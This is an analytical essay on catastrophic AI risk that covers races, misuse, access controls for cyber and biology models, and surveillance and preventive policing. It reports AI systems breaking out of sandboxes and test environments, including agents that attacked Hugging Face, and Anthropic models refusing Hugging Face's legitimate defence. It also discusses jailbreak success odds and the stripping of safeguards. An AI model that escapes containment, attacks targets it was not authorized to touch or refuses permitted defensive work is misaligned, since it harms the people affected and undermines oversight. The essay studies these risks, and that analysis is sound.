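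Bostrom applies the atmospheric-ignition reasoning to AI in note 29 of his article. He considers a race to build machine superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually every mental task. In unfavourable circumstances, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. He classifies this as Type-2a, although it involves a risk of devastation rather than certain harm.

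Suppose the leader's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If the rival is certain to launch unless the leader does so first, launching first halves the risk, so even a leader who cares only about safety could decide to do it. But if both developers could wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent, the race would account for nine of the ten percentage points of risk from the leader launching first.

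This reading assumes that there are only a few leading developers, that one launch could cause a catastrophe, that the developers recognize the danger, and that they would wait if their rivals did. If so, the remedy is an agreement among those developers or their governments, with enough inspection for each to trust the others, or an authority that can make them all wait. Appealing to one developer's conscience is a much weaker remedy. Bostrom notes that calls for voluntary caution may fail when the person taking a risk gains profit or prestige while the whole world shares the danger.

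The race looks like Type-2b if no single launch is decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe competition among companies as well as armies, in which firms automate work, put profits ahead of safety and leave society dependent on AI. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes that catastrophe could come from smaller disruptions that together weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

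On this reading, a pact among three leading laboratories would leave most of the danger in place, because thousands of other firms would keep deploying AI. Governments would need rules or taxes that applied to all of them, and an international agreement to keep firms from moving to countries without such measures. Legal liability could also help. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if it was not careless. This works best for damage that builds up slowly and that courts can trace to particular firms. It offers much weaker protection against a single catastrophic launch, because no company could pay for the damage and courts might no longer exist to order payment.

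If developers would launch the same system on the same day even without a race, the risk is Type-0, meaning they have made an honest mistake about the system's safety. A treaty that only stopped them from competing would not help, because they would all launch anyway. More testing or outside review might reveal the flaw. If no feasible test could reveal it, the only protection would be not to build the system.

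The choice among these readings depends on what would happen if the leading developers could make a binding promise to wait until their systems were safer. If that would remove most of the danger, the race is Type-2a. If other firms would cause the harm anyway, it is Type-2b. If the developers would see no reason to wait, it is Type-0. A real race can contain all three problems, and their balance can change over time. An agreement among three companies might work while only they can build a dangerous system, but not once a hundred others can.

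Well-meaning developers can also cause a disaster by disagreeing about the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a research team that publishes an AI system for biology because it expects the system to save lives. If several teams have similar systems, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will release it.

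The developers could reduce this risk by sharing their evidence and agreeing not to release a system unless most of them thought it was safe. Because such coordination would help, the risk is not Type-0. It isn't a normal race either, since the developers want the same thing and have no conflict of interest for a tax or treaty to correct.

### The cost of a wrong label

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the more basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever, or whatever, controls it, and that too many people treat it mainly as a problem of losing control. Superintelligence could speed up the discovery of cheap ways to cause mass death, which would create a Type-1 vulnerability even if every system obeyed its user.

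The usual response to the danger of losing control is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment offers little protection against a user who intends mass murder. Developers can train a system to refuse such requests, but other people may be able to undo the training. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could make an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

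Nielsen also thinks that the wrong remedy can make things worse. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Alignment researchers developed it, and it helped make ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product. ChatGPT's success then helped start a well-funded race to build more powerful systems. This is good evidence that alignment research can have commercial effects, but it does not show how much sooner dangerous capabilities will arrive.

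Nielsen objects to treating control of AI as the same thing as safety, though he does not deny that AI could escape human control and accepts that keeping control might be useful. The strength of his objection depends partly on how many groups will have superintelligent systems. If many do, one group removing the safeguards is enough to make everyone unsafe. A single group with aligned systems might protect everyone else, but Nielsen thinks this would require totalitarian dominance.

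The opposite mistake is to treat a loss-of-control problem as one of misuse. A government might try to keep AI away from terrorists by allowing only a few approved companies to run the most capable systems and requiring them to check their customers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend similar measures against malicious use. But if a system is misaligned, an approved company could cause a catastrophe by running it, even with good intentions. Checking customers would not reveal the misalignment, and the approval might give the company and the public false confidence.

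The two remedies can also conflict. Independent researchers may need extensive access to a model to find a hidden flaw, but the same access could help someone misuse it. A government unsure which type of risk it faces might limit access to approved researchers, which would reduce the risk of misuse but leave fewer people looking for flaws.

A label can also affect whether people take a danger seriously. Nielsen thinks many people dismiss every catastrophic risk from superintelligence, including human misuse, because they find rogue machines implausible.

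### Other ways to sort AI risks

Hendrycks and colleagues sort AI risks by cause: malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AIs. Malicious use includes Type-1 risks, but also government use of AI for censorship and surveillance. The AI race includes both kinds of Type-2 risk. To address it, they recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

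Hendrycks and colleagues include a category of organizational risks, with Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the *Challenger* space shuttle as examples. Such an accident may look like Type-0 because nobody intended it, but some of an organization's staff can know about a danger that is hidden from its leaders. Bostrom's types tend to obscure this. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI companies could suppress staff concerns, and they recommend a stronger safety culture, internal and external audits, several layers of protection and better information security. These measures are more specific than Bostrom's remedy of greater caution. For rogue AIs, they recommend technical research into how to control systems more intelligent than people.

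Critch and Tsimerman sort risks by intent and consider only events that kill all or almost all humans. They separate unintentional events from those in which a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system intends to kill. An attack counts as intentional even if the attacker meant to kill only some of the victims. If a scenario fits more than one category, they put it in the first one that applies.

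The classification makes it easier to identify who is responsible than to choose a remedy. The "unintentional" category could include both an undetected flaw, which calls for better testing, and a famine caused by thousands of competing firms, which calls for rules that bind them all. If a company rushes out an AI that then decides to kill people, the event counts as intentional killing by AI, regardless of the race that led to the launch. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no solutions, though they say that each category warrants different preventive measures.

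Kasirzadeh distinguishes risks by how they develop. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system turning on humanity. An accumulative one builds up through problems such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability. This category is broader than Type-2b, because the harms can differ in kind and reinforce one another, as in Manheim's account of a fragile civilization. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, reducing the social harms of current AI would also help prevent catastrophe, and making institutions more resilient would help even when nobody can tell which harm will prove critical. But Kasirzadeh does not try to establish how much harm would cause collapse, so the hypothesis gives little guidance on which social harms are urgent.

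AI agents, which can act towards a goal with little supervision, do not fit easily into Bostrom's types, because he defines them in terms of people and states with recognizably human motives. An agent's goals could be unlike any human's, and the threat of prison might not deter it. Governments also cannot treat a million copies of an agent as a million independent people, because the copies may all share the same flaw. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that makes it attack, the chance of any attack stays at about 1 per cent however many copies are running, but nearly all of them might attack together. The four questions still apply to the people who decide to build or release the agent, but they do not cover how to stop it afterwards.

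## Restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities

The danger from a Type-1 risk depends on how many people can cause the harm and what share of them would want to. In the earlier pathogen example, raising the number of capable people from 30,000 to three million made an unlikely attack very likely. Reducing the share would help as much as reducing the number, but nobody knows how to make millions of people less willing to kill. A company can keep the number down by not releasing the capability.

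To lower the risk much, access controls must greatly reduce the number of would-be attackers who can use a dangerous AI capability. Under Bostrom's logarithmic assumption about how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, keeping a capability from half of 10,000 would-be attackers barely lowers the risk, but keeping it from all but ten of them lowers it by 75 per cent. Access controls can sometimes achieve a reduction that large, at least for a while. They work only if attackers need the AI, cannot get a similar one elsewhere, and cannot steal it.

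### Points of control

Developers train the most capable models on clusters that may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Anderljung and Hazell describe two ways to limit who can train such models in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*: export controls on the chips, and rules requiring cloud companies to check who rents them. Neither does much to stop people who already have a trained model from using it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. Export controls can also come too late. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a government may have no remedy once the chips have left the country.

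A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. A developer that keeps the weights secret can prevent outsiders from removing the safeguards and can withdraw the model later. Neither is possible with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. But secret weights can leak. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024). A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, consider this extremely hard to stop.

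With hosted access, the developer runs the model on its own machines and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can check who its customers are, monitor them and close their accounts. These controls stop people who fail the checks, but not those who lie, take over an approved account or go to a less careful company.

A developer can also restrict particular functions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two versions of one model that Anthropic released in November 2026. Filters in the public version, Fable, block high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. Approved customers can apply for Mythos, which has fewer blocks.

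Such restrictions leave most uses of a model open to everyone, but people can try to get around them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into complying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and treats suspicious accounts more strictly.

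Some attacks require physical inputs, which can be controlled without restricting AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that someone with good instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, which helps no matter which AI model an attacker used. Screening misses anyone who owns a synthesis machine or finds a supplier that does not screen. Cyberattacks offer no similar point of control, since most need only a computer and an internet connection.

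### When to restrict access

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone gains a capability, causes harm with it and then faces the consequences. With fake pornography, a company can stop its image model from producing it, social networks can stop it from spreading, and courts can punish whoever made it. Earlier measures tend to block more legitimate uses. A language model that refuses to write about violence, for example, is less useful to a novelist.

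They therefore prefer to act later in the chain where possible. They think restricting capabilities is most warranted when some or all of these conditions hold:

1. The potential harm is especially great compared with the benefits of use.
2. Other measures would not work well enough on their own.
3. Developers can target the restriction so that it has little effect on legitimate users.

The first two conditions make a stronger case for restriction in biology than in cybersecurity. A pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine, and the threat of prison would not deter someone willing to die. Victims of a cyberattack can often repair their systems. The third condition is hard to meet in both fields. Fable blocks most biology research, not just the dangerous part, and finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

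Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the software of most of its security partners could affect more than 100 million people. That would be very serious, but the estimate covers everyone affected, not only deaths, and Bostrom's threshold is 1.2 billion deaths. The restricted cyber models of 2026 are therefore better evidence of how access controls work than of how near a Type-1 catastrophe is.

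### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the first partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations and committed $100 million in usage credits.

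The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Independent security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as severe as the model had estimated. But only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had patches, and some volunteers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

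By October, the reported total was about 135,000 flaws, more than 33,000 of them high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches, or about 7 per cent of the flaws. That percentage is very uncertain because the partners' figures come from only 33 reports and organizations sorted their findings in different ways (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders*, 2026). The totals also do not show how many attacks the fixes prevented. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

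The model did not stay restricted for long. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organizations would join, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It added that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, to the public, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

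According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the US government then banned access to Mythos worldwide, blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, and lifted both restrictions at the end of June. The government could do this only because the companies hosted the models themselves. It could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers of access that replaced Glasswing in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of a test in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each.

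| Access | Who can have it | Work allowed | Blocked trials, out of 50 | Completed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Reviewing code, finding flaws in one's own code | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, some individual researchers | Also investigating incidents and analysing malware | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organizations only | Also authorized break-in tests and simulated attacks | 0 | 34 |
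| Specialized | A few organizations, reviewed with the US government | Also testing power grids, flight systems and similar targets | No safeguards in the test | About two-thirds |

Red Team users completed about as many operations as they would have without any safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise it relies on choosing trustworthy customers and monitoring them. The US government helps approve the highest tier, which also gives it some power over who can use the strongest tools.

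### GPT-6 Astra and the changes since October

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated the model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework for managing dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. In one test, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, which is meant to isolate web pages, and ran commands on the computer.

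OpenAI released Astra but limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and companies from OpenAI's existing programme for trusted security customers. OpenAI declined to name the organizations, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it chose the right ones.

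OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work. An incident in July had already shown how harmful this could be. OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but the models refused, so the company used an open-source Chinese model instead. Access controls had stopped a victim from using the models to defend itself. Even perfect vetting of customers would not have prevented the attack, since no customer was involved.

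Both companies have widened access since October. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research in scope* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI rated it Critical too and offered it first to selected customers approved for offensive security work. It also opened Astra's defensive functions to more organizations and to individual researchers. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-6 Cyber attacked unauthorized targets in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor.

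OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, describes how NATO's communications agency uses the company's cyber models. Anthropic has let business customers use Mythos 5.2 through its code-scanning product even if they have not joined the verification programme. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers still complain that the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

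### How long a restriction lasts

Toner distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models at any given time and restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The first may stay feasible because the most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, but the second gets harder every year because the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million worth of computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

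The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a certain level and an open-weight model matching it. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of the research organization Epoch AI estimated it at four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate about eight months, based on past trends. All these estimates are under a year, and many defenders need longer than that.

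Suppose defenders need nine months to prepare for a new capability, and attackers can download it after five. In the table, month zero is when the capability is first demonstrated.

| Case | Defenders start | Defenders finish | Attackers gain access | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders get access at once | 0 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Restrictions keep defenders out for three months | 3 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
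| Developers delay open release by four months | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Defenders foresee the capability four months early | −4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If each month of exposure carried a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous attack, the total risk would be about 8 per cent in the first case and 13 per cent in the second. A restriction can therefore increase the danger if it delays defenders but not attackers. In practice, defences improve gradually, so defenders who fix the worst flaws first can reduce the risk well before the nine months are over.

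Mythos came close to the second case. Most defenders could not apply for access until October, six months after Anthropic announced the model. By the UK institute's estimate, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills could have appeared by then. Glasswing still helped people outside it, because its partners maintain software that billions use. Publicly available models could also find many of the same flaws as Mythos.

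Defenders may also have to repeat the work. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and kept working with newer Claude models throughout the year. In November, GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Each round of fixes may make the browser safer against older models, but a stronger model can find flaws that earlier rounds missed.

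### What the biology trial found

The case for restricting AI's biological capabilities depends on AI being able to replace scarce skills. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported the one randomized trial that has tested this in a laboratory. They assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for tasks that together resembled making a virus from genetic material. About 5 per cent of the AI group (roughly four people) and 7 per cent of the internet group (roughly five) completed the central steps, a difference too small to mean much. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but this could also have been chance.

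This is evidence against the idea that 2025 AI models could turn large numbers of novices into capable virologists, and it weakens the assumption behind the jump from 30,000 capable people to three million. But Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models, which developers have since replaced several times. Too few people finished to rule out a substantial effect. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they already have the practical skills.

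Toner thought the time to prepare had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI based this on its own evaluations, and the trial shows why good results in such tests may not carry over to a laboratory. There is still a strong argument for preparing early. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that a few weeks might have been enough for major software companies to respond to Mythos, but vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take much longer. Governments that wait for a trial to show a clear danger may have too little time left to prepare.

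### Nonproliferation or adaptation

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for AI nonproliferation, a lasting effort to keep catastrophic capabilities away from malicious actors. The paper separately proposes deterrence between states. Toner describes the three parts of nonproliferation as tracking advanced chips, securing model weights, and building safeguards into models. Supporters see a Type-1 danger, in which AI makes mass attacks much easier and society cannot reliably stop every attempt, so they conclude that the only solution is to prevent malicious people from ever getting the capability.

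Toner accepts the premises of this argument but not its conclusion. She asks readers to imagine that each year a nuclear bomb needed less uranium, at a lower level of enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects the same of AI, where a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Permanent restriction would become more intrusive and less effective.

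Toner proposes treating the delay before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society can prepare. For example, governments could help infrastructure companies improve their security, or they could stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as delaying open releases. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, so that preparation can start sooner.

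Bernardi and colleagues sort such preparations by when they take effect. For a terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure, better detection of intruders and the threat of prosecution could discourage attempts. AI-assisted defences could make an attempt less likely to succeed, and backup systems and rapid repair plans could limit the damage if it succeeded. An attacker would have to get past several protections, which would work whether or not the AI had leaked. The paper presents them as a complement to access controls.

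In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan focus on how such restrictions limit liberty. They consider a government intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm occurs, burdens people not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The June ban on Mythos arguably had all three features. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider nonproliferation brittle, because one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. They fear governments would respond to each failure by demanding more control, such as licences for models or limits on where researchers can travel.

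They support this with the history of computer security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders benefited more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. American agencies also tried and failed to suppress strong encryption, which later became the basis of online banking.

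These are good reasons to doubt restrictions on ordinary hacking tools, but they are weaker for Type-1 risks. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, but society survived and could learn from them. A pathogen that killed billions would leave little chance to learn. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible, so restrictions might have to last much longer in biology than in cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan instead favour intervening in the physical steps of making a pathogen, for example by screening DNA orders, which would not require control over AI models.

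Adaptation also depends on governments doing work they often neglect. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for doing such work competently. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to China's Covid-19 lockdowns, which gained two years but ended in a wave of deaths because the vaccines were weaker and too few elderly people had taken them. They worry that hospitals and water companies could be in a similar position, since many lack the staff to use a powerful model even if a developer offers them one. They want governments to decide who needs help first, pay for tools that suit those organizations, and send engineers to install them.

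Supporters of nonproliferation and supporters of adaptation disagree less than those labels imply. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two while defenders prepare. She concedes that adaptation could fail if AI advances very quickly or if several threats arrive at once. The two sides still disagree about what to do if that time runs out before the defences are ready. By then, an open-weight model would be on private computers around the world, and a government that still wanted to deny people the capability would have to find out what they were running on their computers.

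## Surveillance and preventive policing against misuse by individuals

If attackers already have an open-weight model and the threat of punishment does not deter them, the remaining option for governments is to find people preparing an attack and stop them before they finish. Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing for Type-1 vulnerabilities where the dangerous knowledge is public and the materials are widely available.

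Bostrom says the feasibility of preventive policing depends on how long preparation takes, how much of it the authorities can observe, and whether they can distinguish it from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. Someone making a pathogen would probably need weeks or months of laboratory work, which gives police time, though much of the work would look like ordinary biology. A cyberattack on a power company using AI might take only a few hours to prepare.

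### The High-tech Panopticon

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the Panopticon, a prison where one guard could watch any inmate. Bostrom imagines a version for the whole of society, the High-tech Panopticon, which works as follows:

1. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. People may take it off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles.
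2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio.
3. AI interprets the recording in real time and classifies what the wearer is doing, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
4. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
5. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
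6. Police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. AI systems and human supervisors also monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else such a system could be used.

The system would be far too expensive without AI. If one officer could watch ten feeds at once, monitoring eight billion people would take 800 million officers on every shift. The tags would also solve a problem with open-weight models, which is that a developer cannot see what someone types into a model running at home. The tag would record the keyboard and the screen. For the same reason, Bostrom argues, the authorities would no longer need to break encryption.

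Bostrom says that if the price fell to around $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP, though he does not predict what the actual cost would be. For eight billion people, the total would be $1.12 trillion, or about 0.9 per cent of current world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates.

The arithmetic is right, but the price may not be realistic. At $140 per person a year, 38 cents a day, or about 1.6 cents per hour of recording, has to cover the tag, data transmission, storage, AI analysis and the officers. GDP per person also varies widely between countries. Where it is $1,000, the system would take 14 per cent of it, so richer states would probably have to pay. Bostrom thinks the system could still save money at that price, because it might nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and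 prisons.

### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when it searches for something extremely rare. Suppose that one person in a million is plotting mass destruction, and that the system catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Innocent people | About 800,000 | About 7,999,200,000 | About 8 billion |

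Only about 1 per cent of the people flagged are plotters, or one for every 101 innocent people. Bostrom discusses a similar ratio. He expects that the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after an easily made nuclear weapon had destroyed a few great cities. He mentions milder options, such as denying suspects access to certain materials or making only people on a watch list wear the tag.

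A human check could clear most of the innocent people flagged, but officers would also clear some plotters by mistake. Suppose they clear 99 per cent of the flagged innocent people and 1 per cent of the flagged plotters. About 8,000 innocent people and 7,841 plotters would remain under suspicion, a much better ratio than before the check. But the number of plotters who escape would rise from 80 to 159.

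Missing 80 of the original 8,000 plotters might be tolerable if devastation takes many attacks. If each of the 80 killed a million people, 80 million would die, about 1 per cent of the world's population. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it would be far below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. The original 8,000 could have carried out the 1,200 such attacks needed to reach it.

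The same system fails if one attack is enough to devastate civilization. If each of the 80 plotters it misses has an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing a pathogen that kills billions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55 per cent. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the system could miss only one of the 8,000 plotters. Bostrom thinks society could conceivably survive a technology that lets one person destroy the world, but policing would have to be almost perfect.

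These figures describe a single search, but the Panopticon would run all the time. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 innocent people each day, it would raise 800,000 false alarms daily. If the errors were independent from day to day, it would wrongly flag about 290 million different people over a year. New plotters would also keep appearing.

### Watching AI use instead of people

Companies and governments can also monitor the use of AI, or the things an attacker has to obtain, without recording everybody's daily life.

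| What they monitor | Who does it | What might reveal an attacker | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts on hosted AI models | AI developers | Requests, answers, patterns across accounts | Models that people run themselves |
| Rented computing power | Cloud companies | The customer's identity, the size of the rental | Models small enough for the attacker's own hardware |
| DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | The customer's identity, dangerous sequences | Private synthesis machines, careless suppliers |
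| AI agents | Other AI systems | Behaviour that crosses a set limit | Agents whose owners have removed the monitor |

Developers already monitor accounts on a large scale. Anthropic uses classifiers (models that check requests and answers for signs of harm) and software that summarizes large numbers of conversations to help staff find patterns. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the next steps. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts and uses what it learns to improve its safeguards.

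This is still surveillance, since software has to scan innocent conversations to find the dangerous ones. But someone flagged by mistake usually loses an account rather than their freedom. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* describes a possible mistake. After a security researcher wrote about taking control of a Samsung television to find out what data it collected, OpenAI disabled the researcher's ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit flaws, and by 28 October 2026 the company had not confirmed what prompted the ban.

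Customer checks by cloud companies and DNA suppliers intrude less than general surveillance because they cover only people who buy a particular service, but their coverage is uneven. In the United States, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must assess whether staff are suitable, and federal agencies also vet those staff. Bostrom notes that attackers can look for countries with laxer rules, and that these controls focus on samples of microorganisms, although information and technology are increasingly the main concern. AI that gives good laboratory advice would make this focus on samples a more serious weakness.

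AI agents may act too quickly for people to supervise. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) proposes "policing agents", AI systems that monitor other agents in real time and intervene when their behaviour crosses a defined limit. Antivirus software already works in a similar way. Developers could also build auditing into the agents, or test them under controlled conditions before release.

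Campedelli admits that the idea is provocative. Many AI systems are so opaque that it is hard to define abnormal behaviour, and policing agents could become tools for abusive surveillance. An agent that handles someone's messages and purchases holds a lot of information about that person, so monitoring the agent also means monitoring its user.

### What developers have detected

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Their activities included scams, cyberattacks, covert influence campaigns, and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations. OpenAI found that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods and not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

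Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. The last case matters most for a Type-1 risk because AI apparently supplied a skill the criminal lacked.

Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that attackers' ability to coordinate AI tools had become a better indicator of how much risk they posed than their technical skill.

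Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covered another eight months of cases, including fake dating apps, conventional weapons, biological misuse and systems for monitoring dissidents. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model, involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that the restrictions on those models worked, that attackers did not need the models, or that Anthropic missed some cases.

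These reports show that monitoring catches real criminals, but not what share of them, since a company can count only the misuse it finds. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical.

Detection can also come too late to prevent harm. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists. OpenAI identified almost 100 articles that outlets had already published or syndicated under the journalists' names. Banning a user can still limit the damage after propaganda has been published, but it would achieve almost nothing after the release of a pathogen.

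Companies detect more when they share information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that the company's investigation of a scam network in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp. Attackers can still split their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. An attacker could send the harmless-looking parts of a plan to a monitored model and do the rest on a private one.

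This kind of monitoring does not work on open-weight models run locally, because the developer cannot read the requests and has no account to ban. Attackers may also get unmonitored models by copying closed ones, and the copies may have the originals' skills without their safeguards. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI takes action every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts linked to such copying.

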